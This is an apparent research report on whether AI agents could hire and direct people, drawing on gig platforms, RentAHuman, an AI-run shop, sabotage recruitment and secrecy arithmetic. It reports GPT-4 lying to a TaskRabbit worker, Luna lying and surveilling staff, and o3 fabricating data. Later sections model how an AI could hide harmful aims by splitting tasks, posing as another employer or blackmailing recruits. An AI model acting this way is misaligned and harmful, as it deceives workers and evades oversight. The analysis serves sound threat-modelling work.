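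A strike is hard to sustain when the app can offer each job to anyone still logged in. The employer can also bring in new people. When Just Eat couriers in Switzerland went on strike in November 2026, the company hired strikebreakers who didn't know they were replacing strikers, according to the trade union newspaper article *Just-Eat-Rider streiken jetzt auch in St. Gallen!* (Komposch, 2026).

Only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined Uber in 2013 were still active a little over a year later, according to company data cited by Rosenblat and Stark. "Active" meant having completed at least one trip in the previous six months, so the share who still drove every week must have been lower. If a workforce of 10 million lost half its members every year, it would need about 14,000 recruits a day to stay the same size. Uber's current turnover may be quite different, since long-time drivers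 are presumably less likely to quit than beginners. Despite high turnover, Uber grew from 160,000 US drivers in 2014 to 400,000 a year later.

A ride-hailing platform can survive high turnover because one driver is about as good as another, and passengers don't care whether last week's driver has quit. An employer that needed the same technician to maintain a machine for five years would be in serious trouble with such turnover, however many applicants it had.

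### Do people work as hard for an AI boss?

Most of the Americans in the Quinnipiac poll rejected the idea of an AI supervisor, but people who have one seem to mind less. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 field experiment on the task marketplace Mechanical Turk in which some workers had an AI manager and others a human one. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or future commitment. Yet people surveyed for the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The review also cites five preregistered studies, some with a live manager based on the language model GPT-3, in which people under algorithmic management felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions. So people may do the work and still dislike the arrangement, and their dislike could affect retention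 more than hiring.

Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, tested whether workers would accept less money from an AI. They built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft and recruited 382 players, who had three 10-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. A figure representing the manager watched them. After each round, the manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid a bonus of nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Dong and colleagues randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager:

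| Manager | Average pay per round | Perceived fairness | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | (comparison group) | (comparison group) |
| Human advised by an AI | 26 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI following rules that people had written | 18 cents | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Lower | Lower |

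The rule-based AI rated only 1% of performances as advanced, while human managers gave that rating 46% of the time. Workers under the AI earned about 40% less but, on average, found their treatment just as fair. People tended to feel wronged when a human manager rated them below their own estimate of their skill. This reaction was weaker under the rule-based AI, perhaps because a low score from a machine feels less like an insult.

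This would be useful to an AI recruiter with little money, but the finding is fragile. The second AI cut pay by about 60%, and its workers lost motivation. The estimated drop under the rule-based AI was half as large and could easily have been due to chance, but the experiment can't rule out a small real effect. The players were also mostly young men who worked for about 40 minutes and couldn't talk to one another, whereas Uber drivers compare notes in online forums. When Uber cut fares and sent drivers graphs suggesting they would earn more, they posted the graphs there and called it "Uber math". They blamed the company, even though software delivered the lower fares.

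All of these participants had also already agreed to take part, so the experiments provide some evidence about how people behave under an AI manager, but little about how many would have turned down the job if they had known an AI would manage them.

### What the apps needed, and what an AI could rent

Building these workforces took money as well as good software. A new ride app has too few drivers to attract passengers and too few passengers to keep drivers, so somebody has to pay drivers to wait. Suppose a driver guaranteed $22 an hour completes one $3.20 trip in that hour. The company owes the other $18.80, and 1,000 such drivers working 30 hours a week would cost it $564,000 a week. Uber was still losing money 11 years after its founding. *3 key takeaways from Uber's latest pandemic-impacted quarter* (Abril, 2020) reports that it lost $1.09 billion in one quarter of 2020, though the pandemic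 was keeping many passengers at home.

The companies also needed a brand that people trusted enough to get into a stranger's car, a way to collect card payments and pay drivers, and legal standing. Legal standing can be expensive. Uber took a $479 million charge for legal proceedings in one quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). An AI agent acting alone can't be sued, but its lack of legal standing would also make it hard to get insurance, an operating permit or a bank account.

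Driving was unusually well suited to direction by software. Trips are short and similar, GPS shows whether the car arrived, and the passenger notices if it didn't. Kaufman adds that Uber could turn driving into a commodity only because so many people already knew how to drive.

An AI acting alone would have trouble building such a business, but it might be able to hire workers through an existing one. Dong and colleagues recruited their 382 workers through Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for studies, without needing a famous brand or years of losses. Even Uber sells some of its drivers' labor to other companies. In late 2025, it said it was offering drivers and couriers digital tasks through Uber AI Solutions, its division that sells data work (Uber, 2025).

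| What the apps needed | Could an AI agent acting alone supply it? | Could it rent it from an existing platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Money to keep idle workers available | Only if it were very rich | Yes, for a fee on each job |
| A trusted name | Probably not at first | Yes, since workers mainly need to trust the platform to pay |
| Legal standing | No | Partly, but the platform usually expects a customer it can hold responsible |
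| A way to pay | In cryptocurrency | Yes, if it has an account and a payment method that the platform accepts |
| Short, standard, checkable tasks | It can write the instructions, but often can't check the result | Only if the job is close to something the platform already sells |

Renting labor through a platform also means the customer doesn't have to retain workers, because the platform replaces those who leave, and the customer may never notice. But it makes secrecy harder, because the platform records every job and who ordered it. An agent working for a company can use the company's account, but one acting without permission would have to borrow, buy or steal an account, or use one of the few marketplaces built for AI agents.

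The last row of the table probably describes the tightest limit. A customer of a courier app can buy the delivery of a box but not an afternoon of the courier's time. An AI could get a computer moved across town and plugged in by ordering a delivery and then hiring someone from an odd-job site such as TaskRabbit. It couldn't get a data center wired this way, because the job takes months, each stage depends on the one before, and someone qualified has to inspect it. Electricians advertise online, but they usually want to know about the building before they quote a price.

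## AI agents as employers: the record so far

The best-known case of an AI hiring a person also took place on TaskRabbit. Before OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023, the testing group ARC Evals (now METR) had an early version try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The model hired a worker and falsely denied being a robot. The lie got more attention than the testers had expected. ARC Evals' account, *The TaskRabbit example*, describes how much help the model had.

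The testers told the model to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee, and to get the login details. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. The model couldn't use a browser, so a researcher described each page to it in text and did the typing and clicking. The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account about 15 minutes after saying hello.

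When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and decided to delegate it to a second copy of itself, which could not have solved it either. A researcher replaced this plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The model sent the worker a screenshot, got the answer and met another puzzle. The worker asked, laughing, whether the customer was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal this and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the second puzzle too, but the model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before entering the answer, and by then the puzzle had expired. The testers ended the attempt there.

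This episode no longer shows what AI can do, since current agents operate a browser themselves, but it is still a useful record of how one worker behaved. The worker took a slightly odd job from a stranger, did every part of it quickly and accepted the excuse. The failure was on the employer's side. But people had decided to hire, opened the TaskRabbit account and supplied the money.

### How an agent hires on RentAHuman

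RentAHuman is a marketplace meant for AI agents, unlike TaskRabbit, which was designed for human customers. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman in early February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

An agent can connect to the site in two ways. It can send requests directly through an application programming interface (API), as any program can, or it can use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving AI models outside tools. With MCP, hiring someone becomes one of the actions a model can take, like searching the web. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) describes how an agent can search for people by skill, location and hourly rate and book one of them. An agent can also post a listing, which the site calls a bounty, and wait for applications.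 People can do all of this too, through the ordinary website.

Suppose an agent needs a picture of a shop window. It posts the shop's location, the pay and the proof it requires, such as a photograph with location data. It picks one of the applicants, and the site holds the money in escrow so that neither side can take it during the job. The worker uploads the photograph, and the site releases the payment once the agent confirms the task, as Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026) explains. This resembles Buterin's example of the $500 website, except that a company holds the money instead of a smart contract. The agent still has to decide whether the photograph is genuine.

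RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers and 4.8 million visits within two weeks, and by early December it listed more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries. If registered workers and profiles are the same thing, more than two-thirds joined in the first two weeks, and only about 6,000 a week have joined since. Press coverage would produce this pattern, but if many workers had been earning money and telling their friends, sign-ups would probably have held up better.

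### Half a million workers and 303 listings

On February 20, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 publicly visible listings. The listings had places for anywhere from one worker to hundreds, for a total of 12,049. About a third of the listings came through the API or MCP.

| How the employer posted | Listings | Views | Applications | Share of places filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 389,421 | 21,393 | 1.1% |
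| API | 52 | 102,614 | 4,906 | 0.4% |
| MCP | 47 | 76,913 | 3,654 | 0.3% |
| All | 303 | 568,948 | 29,953 | 0.8% |

Some of the study's figures are inconsistent. Its text gives 50,953 applications, exactly 21,000 more than the total in its table, so one number is probably a typing error. According to the text, 295 of the 303 listings also had at least one place filled, which can't be right because 168 were still open with nobody hired. The 295 seems to be the number of filled places. That would make the fill rate (the share of advertised places that employers filled) 2.4%, whereas the 0.8% in the table implies about 96 filled places.

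Whichever figures are correct, applications outnumbered places. There were between 2.5 and 4.2 applications for every place, and between 100 and 530 for every place that an employer filled. The median listing received 29 applications and the most popular received 7,815, so some listings with hundreds of places may have had too few applicants. In the other listings, employers left places empty despite having enough applicants.

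Registration was a poor guide to how many people were looking for work. Even if every application came from a different worker, fewer than one in ten registered workers had applied for any of these jobs. Many of the others may have seen a $25 job with 29 applicants and decided it wasn't worth applying.

The median listing offered $25 per worker, excluding two joke listings that offered about $1 million each. More than a third of the listings offered less than $10. A listing with 500 places at $1 counts only once in this median, so the typical place probably paid much less than $25. Even if all 295 filled places had paid $25, the workers would have earned about $7,400 in total. Liteplo claimed in Y Combinator's company profile, *RentAHuman*, that the site itself had $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks.

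Workers could also do a job and not get paid. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, then followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The employer never accepted the application, so it gained a follower and owed nothing. Escrow doesn't prevent this, because it protects only workers the employer has formally chosen. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 recorded no filled places. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that the trick was widespread, though employers may also have closed listings they no longer wanted.

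Some of the 99 listings that came through a program look like things an agent might want done:

- An account called Clawdia wanted someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.
- A system called GroundAssist posted seven listings that asked people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to an address where software would collect it.
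- An account called Cursor Agent, which was apparently running inside a code editor, tried to hand off seven software and design tasks.
- An account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body." It got 31 applications.

Software probably posted many of these, since one MCP account put up 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. But a person with a simple script can post that fast, and a person may also have told the agent what to ask for. The count may also miss some agents' listings, because an agent that uses the website through a browser looks just like a human customer. The figure of 99 is therefore a count of listings by how they arrived, and we can't tell from it how many an AI thought of.

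Mehta and Deshkumar were mainly looking for abuse, and they found several listings for opening batches of Gmail accounts and one for an engineer to attend job interviews under another person's profile. These listings also attracted plenty of applicants, including 87 for one of the Gmail listings.

### Who was doing the hiring

By late spring, most employers on RentAHuman still appeared to be people. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings on May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and removed advertisements and other posts that didn't offer a task. Of the 779 left, 676 were labeled "human", 72 were labeled as from an agent or bot, and 31 were labeled "other". The 72 agent or bot listings appeared under only 20 names, with half of the listings under a single name.

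These labels deserve little trust. Employers or the site assign them, and in February all 99 listings posted through a program were labeled "human", so the real number of agent employers could be much higher than 20. But Liteplo, who had an incentive to play up the agents' role, told Pérez Colomé (2026) in *Hire a human* that "most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents."

Rival marketplaces had even fewer listings. Human Pages supplied the one remaining listing in YeckehZaare's collection, and GoHireHumans supplied none. The Human Pages listing was among the 72 with an agent or bot label. When YeckehZaare checked again in August, GoHireHumans had four listings and Human Pages had none open.

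The listings give some idea of what agents might use people for. Coders who read each one found that 75% of the tasks labeled as coming from an agent or bot required some action in the physical world, compared with 48.5% of all tasks. Thirty of the 72 agent listings were for research fieldwork. A difference like this would be expected if agents do the digital work themselves and hire people for the rest. However, YeckehZaare treats it as a hypothesis to test on new data, because so few employers posted the agent listings.

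YeckehZaare mainly studied the proof that workers have to provide. More than a third of the listings asked for photographs, 31% for something that identified the worker, and 19% for work or evidence on several separate occasions. An agent that can't visit the site has to get the evidence from the worker, who gives up time and privacy that the advertised price doesn't reflect. A $10 job that takes a few minutes is less attractive if the worker also has to take a bus to photograph something and send a copy of their passport.

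People have completed some of these jobs. In October 2026 someone earned $70 for holding up a sign in a Budapest square for two hours. The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", but the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler had placed the order to try out the site. In Porto someone accepted €9 for an unexplained request to walk slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and film it.

Futurism reported that holding signs had become the site's standard job within weeks of its launch. According to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*, the most heavily promoted sign job was a contest that paid three people, while everyone else held up a sign for free. The same article reported about 70 connected agents and a $40 job collecting a package in San Francisco, which had 30 applicants but was still not done after two days.

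The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarizes how Wired reporter Reece Rogers tried to earn money on the site in its first weeks. Rogers asked for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no reply. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of a startup. When he hesitated, it sent ten messages in 24 hours and followed up by email. He then agreed to put up flyers for 50 cents each and took a cab to collect them, but the contact changed the meeting place during the ride and the flyers weren't ready. After two days Rogers had earned nothing, and every task had turned out to be publicity for an AI startup.

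Eva Wolfangel of Die Zeit also tried to use the site and interviewed people who had signed up. According to Artificial Studio's account of her investigation, none of the hype about AI agents managing human labor at scale was true.

### A shop with an AI manager

The only long-term jobs in this record had a company's backing. In April 2026 Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses, opened a shop called Andon Market in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna (unrelated to the animated singer) in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit.

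Luna could use a company credit card, a phone, email, the internet and the shop's security cameras, according to AI Directory's *Andon Labs opens San Francisco store managed by AI agent Luna*. It decided what kind of shop to run, set the prices and opening hours, and chose the stock. It found contractors on Yelp to paint the shop and deal with the furniture. It then advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time employees. Later that month, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that staff, including the store lead, Felix Johnson, were greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

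Luna mixed up employees' schedules and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna lied about things it had done in the store, watched its employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. A manager at Andon Labs can correct a schedule for two employees in a few minutes, but such mistakes would make people quit if Luna employed 2,000.

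It is still unclear whether the business will succeed. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, mentions growing revenue, deals with local artists and a book club, and concedes that novelty brings customers in only once. Two full-time workers on $25 an hour would cost about $104,000 a year, more than Luna's initial budget. If the shop doesn't sell enough to cover their wages, someone else will have to keep paying them.

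Andon Labs legally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported. Luna didn't tell applicants that it was an AI, according to AI Directory, so their applications don't show whether they were willing to work for one. Like most people who take a job in a shop, they presumably wanted a regular wage from a firm they could hold legally responsible.

The hiring is more impressive. Andon Labs also runs a café. When it needed a barista, the agent in charge posted the job, read the résumés, held phone interviews and made offers without a person deciding anything. In the TaskRabbit test three years earlier, a researcher had to click the buttons for the model. An agent can now get through an ordinary recruitment process if a company backs the offer.

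### An event that agents organized

Agents have also gathered people without paying them. In AI Village, a project by AI Digest, several AI models each have a computer with internet access, and they share a group chat that human visitors can join. In 2025, four of the agents set out to write an interactive story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people came to the event in a San Francisco park on June 18, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

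The agents wrote the story, made slides and a website, set up a sign-up form and promoted the event on Twitter, but they could not find a place to hold it. They sent eight emails to venues in 26 days, and the only venue that negotiated with them asked for $7,500. OpenAI's o3 had made up the budget, which was too small anyway. It also made up a mailing list of 93 names, and all four agents spent four days searching for it while people in the chat kept telling them it had never existed.

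The organizers eventually told the agents to give up on finding a venue and pick a park, and provided someone to stream the event. Visitors to the chat helped the agents get through CAPTCHAs, pointed out that the sign-up form was broken and offered to phone a library for them.

The agents still needed a person to run the event on site, and three people offered almost at once. Two people on the sign-up list agreed by email, and Larissa Schiavo responded to a tweet the day before the event. Schiavo recalled volunteering mainly because it sounded interesting, and getting instructions 15 minutes later from the agent Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Schiavo read the slides aloud, and the audience voted on what should happen next in the story.

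The event drew 23 people, less than a quarter of the goal, but that was a fairly good turnout given that Sonnet's Twitter account had only about 400 followers. Some of those who came probably heard about it from AI Digest's own followers. The models are now well out of date, and a current agent would be much less likely to spend four days on a mailing list that didn't exist. It is harder to predict whether strangers would be as willing to help again. AI Digest described the gathering as the first event that AIs had organized, which was a good reason to attend but would be a much weaker one once such events were common.

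### Why there were more workers than work

In all of these cases, willing people were easier to find than an agent with a job to offer and the means to pay for it. RentAHuman had hundreds of thousands of profiles but, in May, 71 listings labeled as coming from an agent or bot. The AI Village agents needed one facilitator and had three volunteers.

The lack of jobs has fairly ordinary causes. Agents mostly do what their principals ask, and most of that is computer work. Principals who need physical work done already have better places to find workers. Luna, probably the most serious employer among these agents, used Indeed and Yelp, which have far more tradespeople and job seekers than a new site known for sign-holding. RentAHuman reports some more substantial business, including an AI-managed laundromat and the collection of household videos for training robots, but the videos are for AI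 and robotics companies. Because workers applied and hardly anybody hired them, the low fill rate is weak evidence that willing labor would run short.

For small tasks that people can do anywhere, the surplus of applicants is good evidence that recruitment would be easy. An agent with $25,000 and an account on RentAHuman could offer 1,000 people $25 each to photograph a building near their home. Mehta and Deshkumar counted at least 29,953 applications in two weeks, even though most of the jobs paid $25 or less and most employers didn't reply. An agent that replied promptly and paid everyone would be more appealing than most of those employers.

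Recruiting gets much harder if the job is in a particular place. Spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people, 787,000 profiles would come to about one for every 10,000 people, or 100 in a city of a million. If one in ten applied, the agent would have ten candidates. That could be enough to get a package collected, but the ten probably wouldn't include an electrician. San Francisco surely has more profiles than average, and a remote mining region in Chile, where one of Lee's indispensable jobs might be, surely has fewer.

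None of these agents tried to keep hundreds of people at work for months, so the record doesn't show whether one could. A large employer would also face a different labor market. When hundreds of thousands of people compete for a few hundred jobs, an employer can pay badly, change the meeting point and demand extra photographs, and somebody will still apply. An agent that wanted 100,000 workers every day would soon run out of people who were curious or had a free afternoon. It would then have to hire people who already drive for Uber or stock shelves, and match what those jobs pay.

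## Whether people will serve a hidden or harmful purpose, and keep quiet

Most jobs that AI agents have offered people so far have been odd but harmless. If an AI system tried to recruit people for something they would object to, they might refuse or tell someone.

How serious this is depends on what the workers know. Suppose the 1,000 photographs all show electrical substations and will help somebody attack them. The recruiter could tell the photographers this, or it could say the pictures are for a map and give each person one address, so that the task seems routine to everyone. Or a photographer might get five addresses, notice that all of them are substations, wonder why anyone would pay for this, and take the pictures anyway.

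| What the worker knows | Why the worker might refuse | What the worker could tell the police |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose | Conscience, or fear of prison | The plan, or much of it |
| Only a harmless piece | Mainly low pay | One errand, if anybody asks |
| Enough to be suspicious | Unease, which more money may overcome | A strange job, and what seemed strange about it |

### Suspicious jobs get plenty of applicants

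Some listings on RentAHuman should have made a careful applicant hesitate. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted 35 of the 303 listings into types of abuse, though their test of screening rules implies a total of 51. The abusive listings for which they give a figure drew between 8 and 87 applications each, and the median for the whole site was 29. An offer of $150 for each verified account on a financial platform drew 35 applications. A request for help with one-time login codes, which normally keep strangers out of an account, drew 79.

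So a dubious purpose doesn't seem to have deterred many people. But applying takes only a minute, and employers filled hardly any places on the site, so we don't know how many applicants would have done the work. The label "abuse" is also broad enough to include the calls to a public library about its opening hours, which most people would make without hesitation.

Task scams show people going further than applying. In these scams, a stranger offers online work in an unexpected text message, and the recruit then spends hours liking videos or rating products in an app that displays growing commissions. The first small payouts are often real. Then the app demands a deposit, usually in cryptocurrency, before the recruit can finish the next set of tasks and withdraw the earnings, and the recruit never sees the money again. According to FTC's *Paying to get paid* (2024), about 5,000 people reported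 task scams in 2023 and about 20,000 in the first half of 2024 alone. (These are estimates, which FTC staff made by reading samples of 500 job-scam reports a year.)

The true number of recruits is probably much higher. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. If that rate holds for task scams, 20,000 reports in six months would mean roughly 400,000 people, although some of them will have spotted the fraud before doing any work. Reported losses from job scams in general rose from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024, according to FTC figures, and Merritt (2025), in *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common*, describes a 19% rise in reports in the first half of 2025.

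Many of these workers had some reason to be suspicious. They didn't know who the employer was, and the FTC points out that paying people to rate or "like" things online is illegal, so even a real job of this kind would have been improper. When recruits hesitated to pay the deposit, the scammers often invited them to a group chat where fake colleagues described their success. An AI could run both the app and the fake colleagues' accounts. But the workers believed they were earning good money for very light work, and the work was worthless, so task scams are better evidence about recruiting people than about getting useful work from them.

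### Saboteurs hired through a screen

The best evidence about people who know they are doing harm comes from sabotage in Europe since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. European officials attribute many of the attacks to Russian intelligence services, which have hired amateurs through messaging apps. Russia denies this.

*More of the Same* (2026), a report by ICCT, a counterterrorism research institute in The Hague, counts 151 incidents up to February 2026 and 172 people whom investigators have linked to them. About 95% of the 172 were ordinary people with no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Eleven were 16 or 17, and another 14 were between 18 and 21. People in the largest group came from former Soviet states, were mostly in their thirties to fifties, and often had debts or no job. Only 26 of the 172 clearly supported the Kremlin, and all but one of the sympathizers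 were also motivated by money.

The pay was modest. About half of the 172 traveled to another country for the job, and most of those travelers received a few hundred euros. *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, describes offers ranging from a few dollars for graffiti to $10,000 for serious crimes such as murder.

Recruitment has been heavier inside Ukraine. Perepechko, in *Since spring 2024, over 700 people recruited by the Russian Federation*, reports that Ukrainian authorities had detained more than 700 people, about 175 of them under 18, for taking jobs that promised $100 to $1,000. According to Ukrainian Security Service figures published by the media organization IMI, 55% of the recruits the service had exposed were unemployed, and only 7% had been convicted of a crime before a stranger persuaded them to commit a serious one.

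The Security Service says most of them knew what they were doing, though it had to rely on what detainees were willing to admit. Some did not know. Two friends in Kharkiv, aged 15 and 16, thought they were playing a game with cash prizes, in which they went to places on a map and took pictures. According to the Security Service, Russian forces used the information for airstrikes on the city.

Others knew the job was a crime but were wrong about the employer. SSU (2026), the Security Service's own website, describes Russian recruiters posing as Ukrainian officers, so some recruits think they are serving their own country. In another case that ICCT describes, handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist chat group and falsely claimed that people of color lived in the house they wanted attacked. An AI could likewise pretend to be whichever employer each recruit would prefer, so it would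 not need to find people willing to commit crimes for an AI.

Groups outside Russia also use this method. In October 2026 a British court sentenced a Norwegian teenager to 20 years in prison over a murder plot. Reuters' *Norwegian teen jailed for 20 years for UK murder plot* (2026) reported that a Swedish criminal group had recruited the teenager online, and that the group's clients include the Iranian state.

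This evidence shows that money and a messaging app can get some strangers to do serious harm, but not that a recruiter could find very many of them. A large country's intelligence services spent four years on the European campaign, and investigators have identified 172 participants. The services may not have wanted many more, and the real number must be higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to approach the workforce that Timothy Lee thinks an AI would need.

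### How well the saboteurs worked

*A man who set fire to homes linked to Starmer* (Burrows, 2026) describes one of these recruits, Roman Lavrynovych, a 21-year-old Ukrainian in London. A Russian-speaking handler known as El Money found him online and first paid him to put up posters and graffiti. El Money then offered him larger sums to set fire to a car and two homes linked to the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, and asked for videos as proof.

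The fires injured nobody and did little damage. One video lasted seconds, and another was mostly the sound of striking matches in the dark. El Money, who wanted publicity, complained that no articles had appeared. But counterterrorism police had noticed the fires, and in June 2026 a jury convicted Lavrynovych and an accomplice. Associated Press' *2 men jailed in UK over Starmer arson plot* (2026) reported that both went to prison. El Money never paid for the fires, and nobody has caught the person or people behind the name.

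Participants in a RUSI workshop said that saboteurs often don't receive what their handlers promised. An 18-year-old who burned an IKEA store in Lithuania got a used car instead of €10,000. Cheating workers saves money, but it would make it harder for an AI to hire the same people again or get them to recommend the job to friends. ICCT says friends played a crucial part in recruiting the youngest saboteurs.

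Attackers carried out 89 of the first 110 incidents in ICCT's data, and the authorities prevented the other 21, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti. These figures don't show how often hired saboteurs complete the job, because security services keep some foiled plots secret and nobody would hear about a recruit who agreed to start a fire and then stayed at home.

The chance of arrest also varies a lot by country. SSU's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* lists more than 300 acts of sabotage and terrorism in Ukraine in 2026, of which the authorities had solved 249, or roughly four in five. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified anyone. ICCT can only describe people whom investigators have identified, so its data may make saboteurs look clumsier than they are.

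Russia seems to have found amateurs inadequate for some purposes. Poland's internal security service says that in 2024 and 2025 Russia put more emphasis on cells drawn from organized crime, and that it prefers people with police or military experience, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026). This may mean amateurs were unreliable, or only that Russia wanted to attempt harder attacks. Russia still uses amateurs in Ukraine, where attacks and attempted attacks using local recruits rose from 9 in 2024 to 61 in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026).

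Sabotage is also unusually forgiving of failure. RUSI notes that even a failed attack can spread fear and use up police time, so a handler can accept a high failure rate that someone building a power plant couldn't.

Keeping saboteurs seems to have required more than money. Ukrainian police say that handlers gradually draw recruits into worse crimes and then control them through threats or blackmail, and Lavrynovych told the court that El Money had threatened him. People who work under threat are no longer willing labor. A recruit who has already committed one crime is easy to blackmail, so an AI that got people to do a first illegal job for pay might be able to keep them without paying them again.

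### Taking orders from a machine

El Money was presumably a person, or several people. It is less clear how readily people would do wrong for a machine, because most experiments have looked at people giving the orders. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (Nature, 2025) had people instruct either a machine or another person to do tasks in which cheating paid. In a tax-reporting task, people who instructed a machine meant it to declare 82.9% of the income on average, only slightly less than the 85.0% meant by those who instructed a person. But machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

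This suggests that a dishonest AI would find other AIs better accomplices than people for anything it could do online. It would need people mainly for physical jobs, and the experiment indicates that at least some of them would balk at instructions a machine would follow.

Two studies come closer to the reverse case. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues gave people advice to read, then let them lie about a die roll for money. Advice to lie made people more dishonest, and advice written by an AI had about as much effect as advice written by a person, even when readers knew the source. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier and colleagues had a small robot or a human experimenter tell people to keep renaming computer files, a deliberately tedious job. With the human, 86% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot.

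The stakes in both studies were trivial, and current AI is far more persuasive than a 2013 robot. The results are consistent if people will accept a machine's encouragement to do something that benefits them but feel less obliged to obey it when they would rather stop. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a real case of encouragement. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who had a mental illness, told a chatbot companion that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot called the idea "very wise". The judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason Chail went ahead. But Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, so the case doesn't show an AI recruiting someone for its own plan.

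People might also cheat an AI boss more than a human one. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person. An AI that admitted it was an AI might therefore receive more old photographs passed off as new. It could avoid this by posing as a human, as GPT-4 did with the TaskRabbit worker.

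### The arithmetic of leaks

Barnett argues that every extra ally makes exposure more likely. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of exposing a plan, the plan stays hidden with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 1,000 people who each have a 0.1% chance of exposing it, that probability is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. With 10,000 people, it is about 1 in 22,000.

| People who know the plan | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each | 0.01% chance each |
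|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

Turnover makes secrecy harder because people who quit remember what they learned. A workforce of 1,000 that replaces half its members every year has employed 2,500 people after three years. If each of them has a 0.1% chance of revealing the plan, it has only an 8% chance of still being secret by then.

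People who turn down the job may also know about it. If the recruiter has to tell ten people the truth for each one who accepts, hiring 1,000 workers means telling 10,000. Ukraine's experience suggests that some of them will report it. Its Security Service set up a chatbot for reporting attempted recruitment in December 2024, and by the following April it had received more than 5,000 reports, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “Bust FSB agent” chatbot receives 5,000 reports of Russian recruitment attempts* (2025). By August 2026, 260 children had also contacted the authorities after Russian recruiters approached them. Ukrainians are probably much more likely to report such offers than people elsewhere, because their country is at war and their government asks them to look out for recruiters.

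The result depends almost entirely on *p*, which is very hard to measure. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), using three secrets that eventually came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment and the FBI's use of faulty forensic evidence. He estimated that each person involved had about a four in a million chance per year of exposing the secret. Even at that rate, a faked moon landing involving about 411,000 people would almost certainly be exposed within four years. But 1,000 people would have a 99.6% chance of keeping a secret for a year, and 10,000 people would have a 96% chance.

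Critics objected that Grimes had studied only secrets that got out. Leaving out the ones that held, which we can't observe, makes people look more likely to talk than they are. Another objection is that many of the employees Grimes counted may have known nothing about the secret, so the leak rate among those who did would be higher. The people in these cases also had careers to lose and some loyalty to their institutions. Somebody who took a $25 job from an anonymous account has neither, which is one reason to think that four in a million is much too low for hired strangers.

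The formula also assumes that leaks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an investigation, and each person has a 0.2% chance of talking if it happens and no chance otherwise. Each person's overall chance of talking is still 0.1%, but the chance that 1,000 people all keep the secret rises from 37% to 57%.

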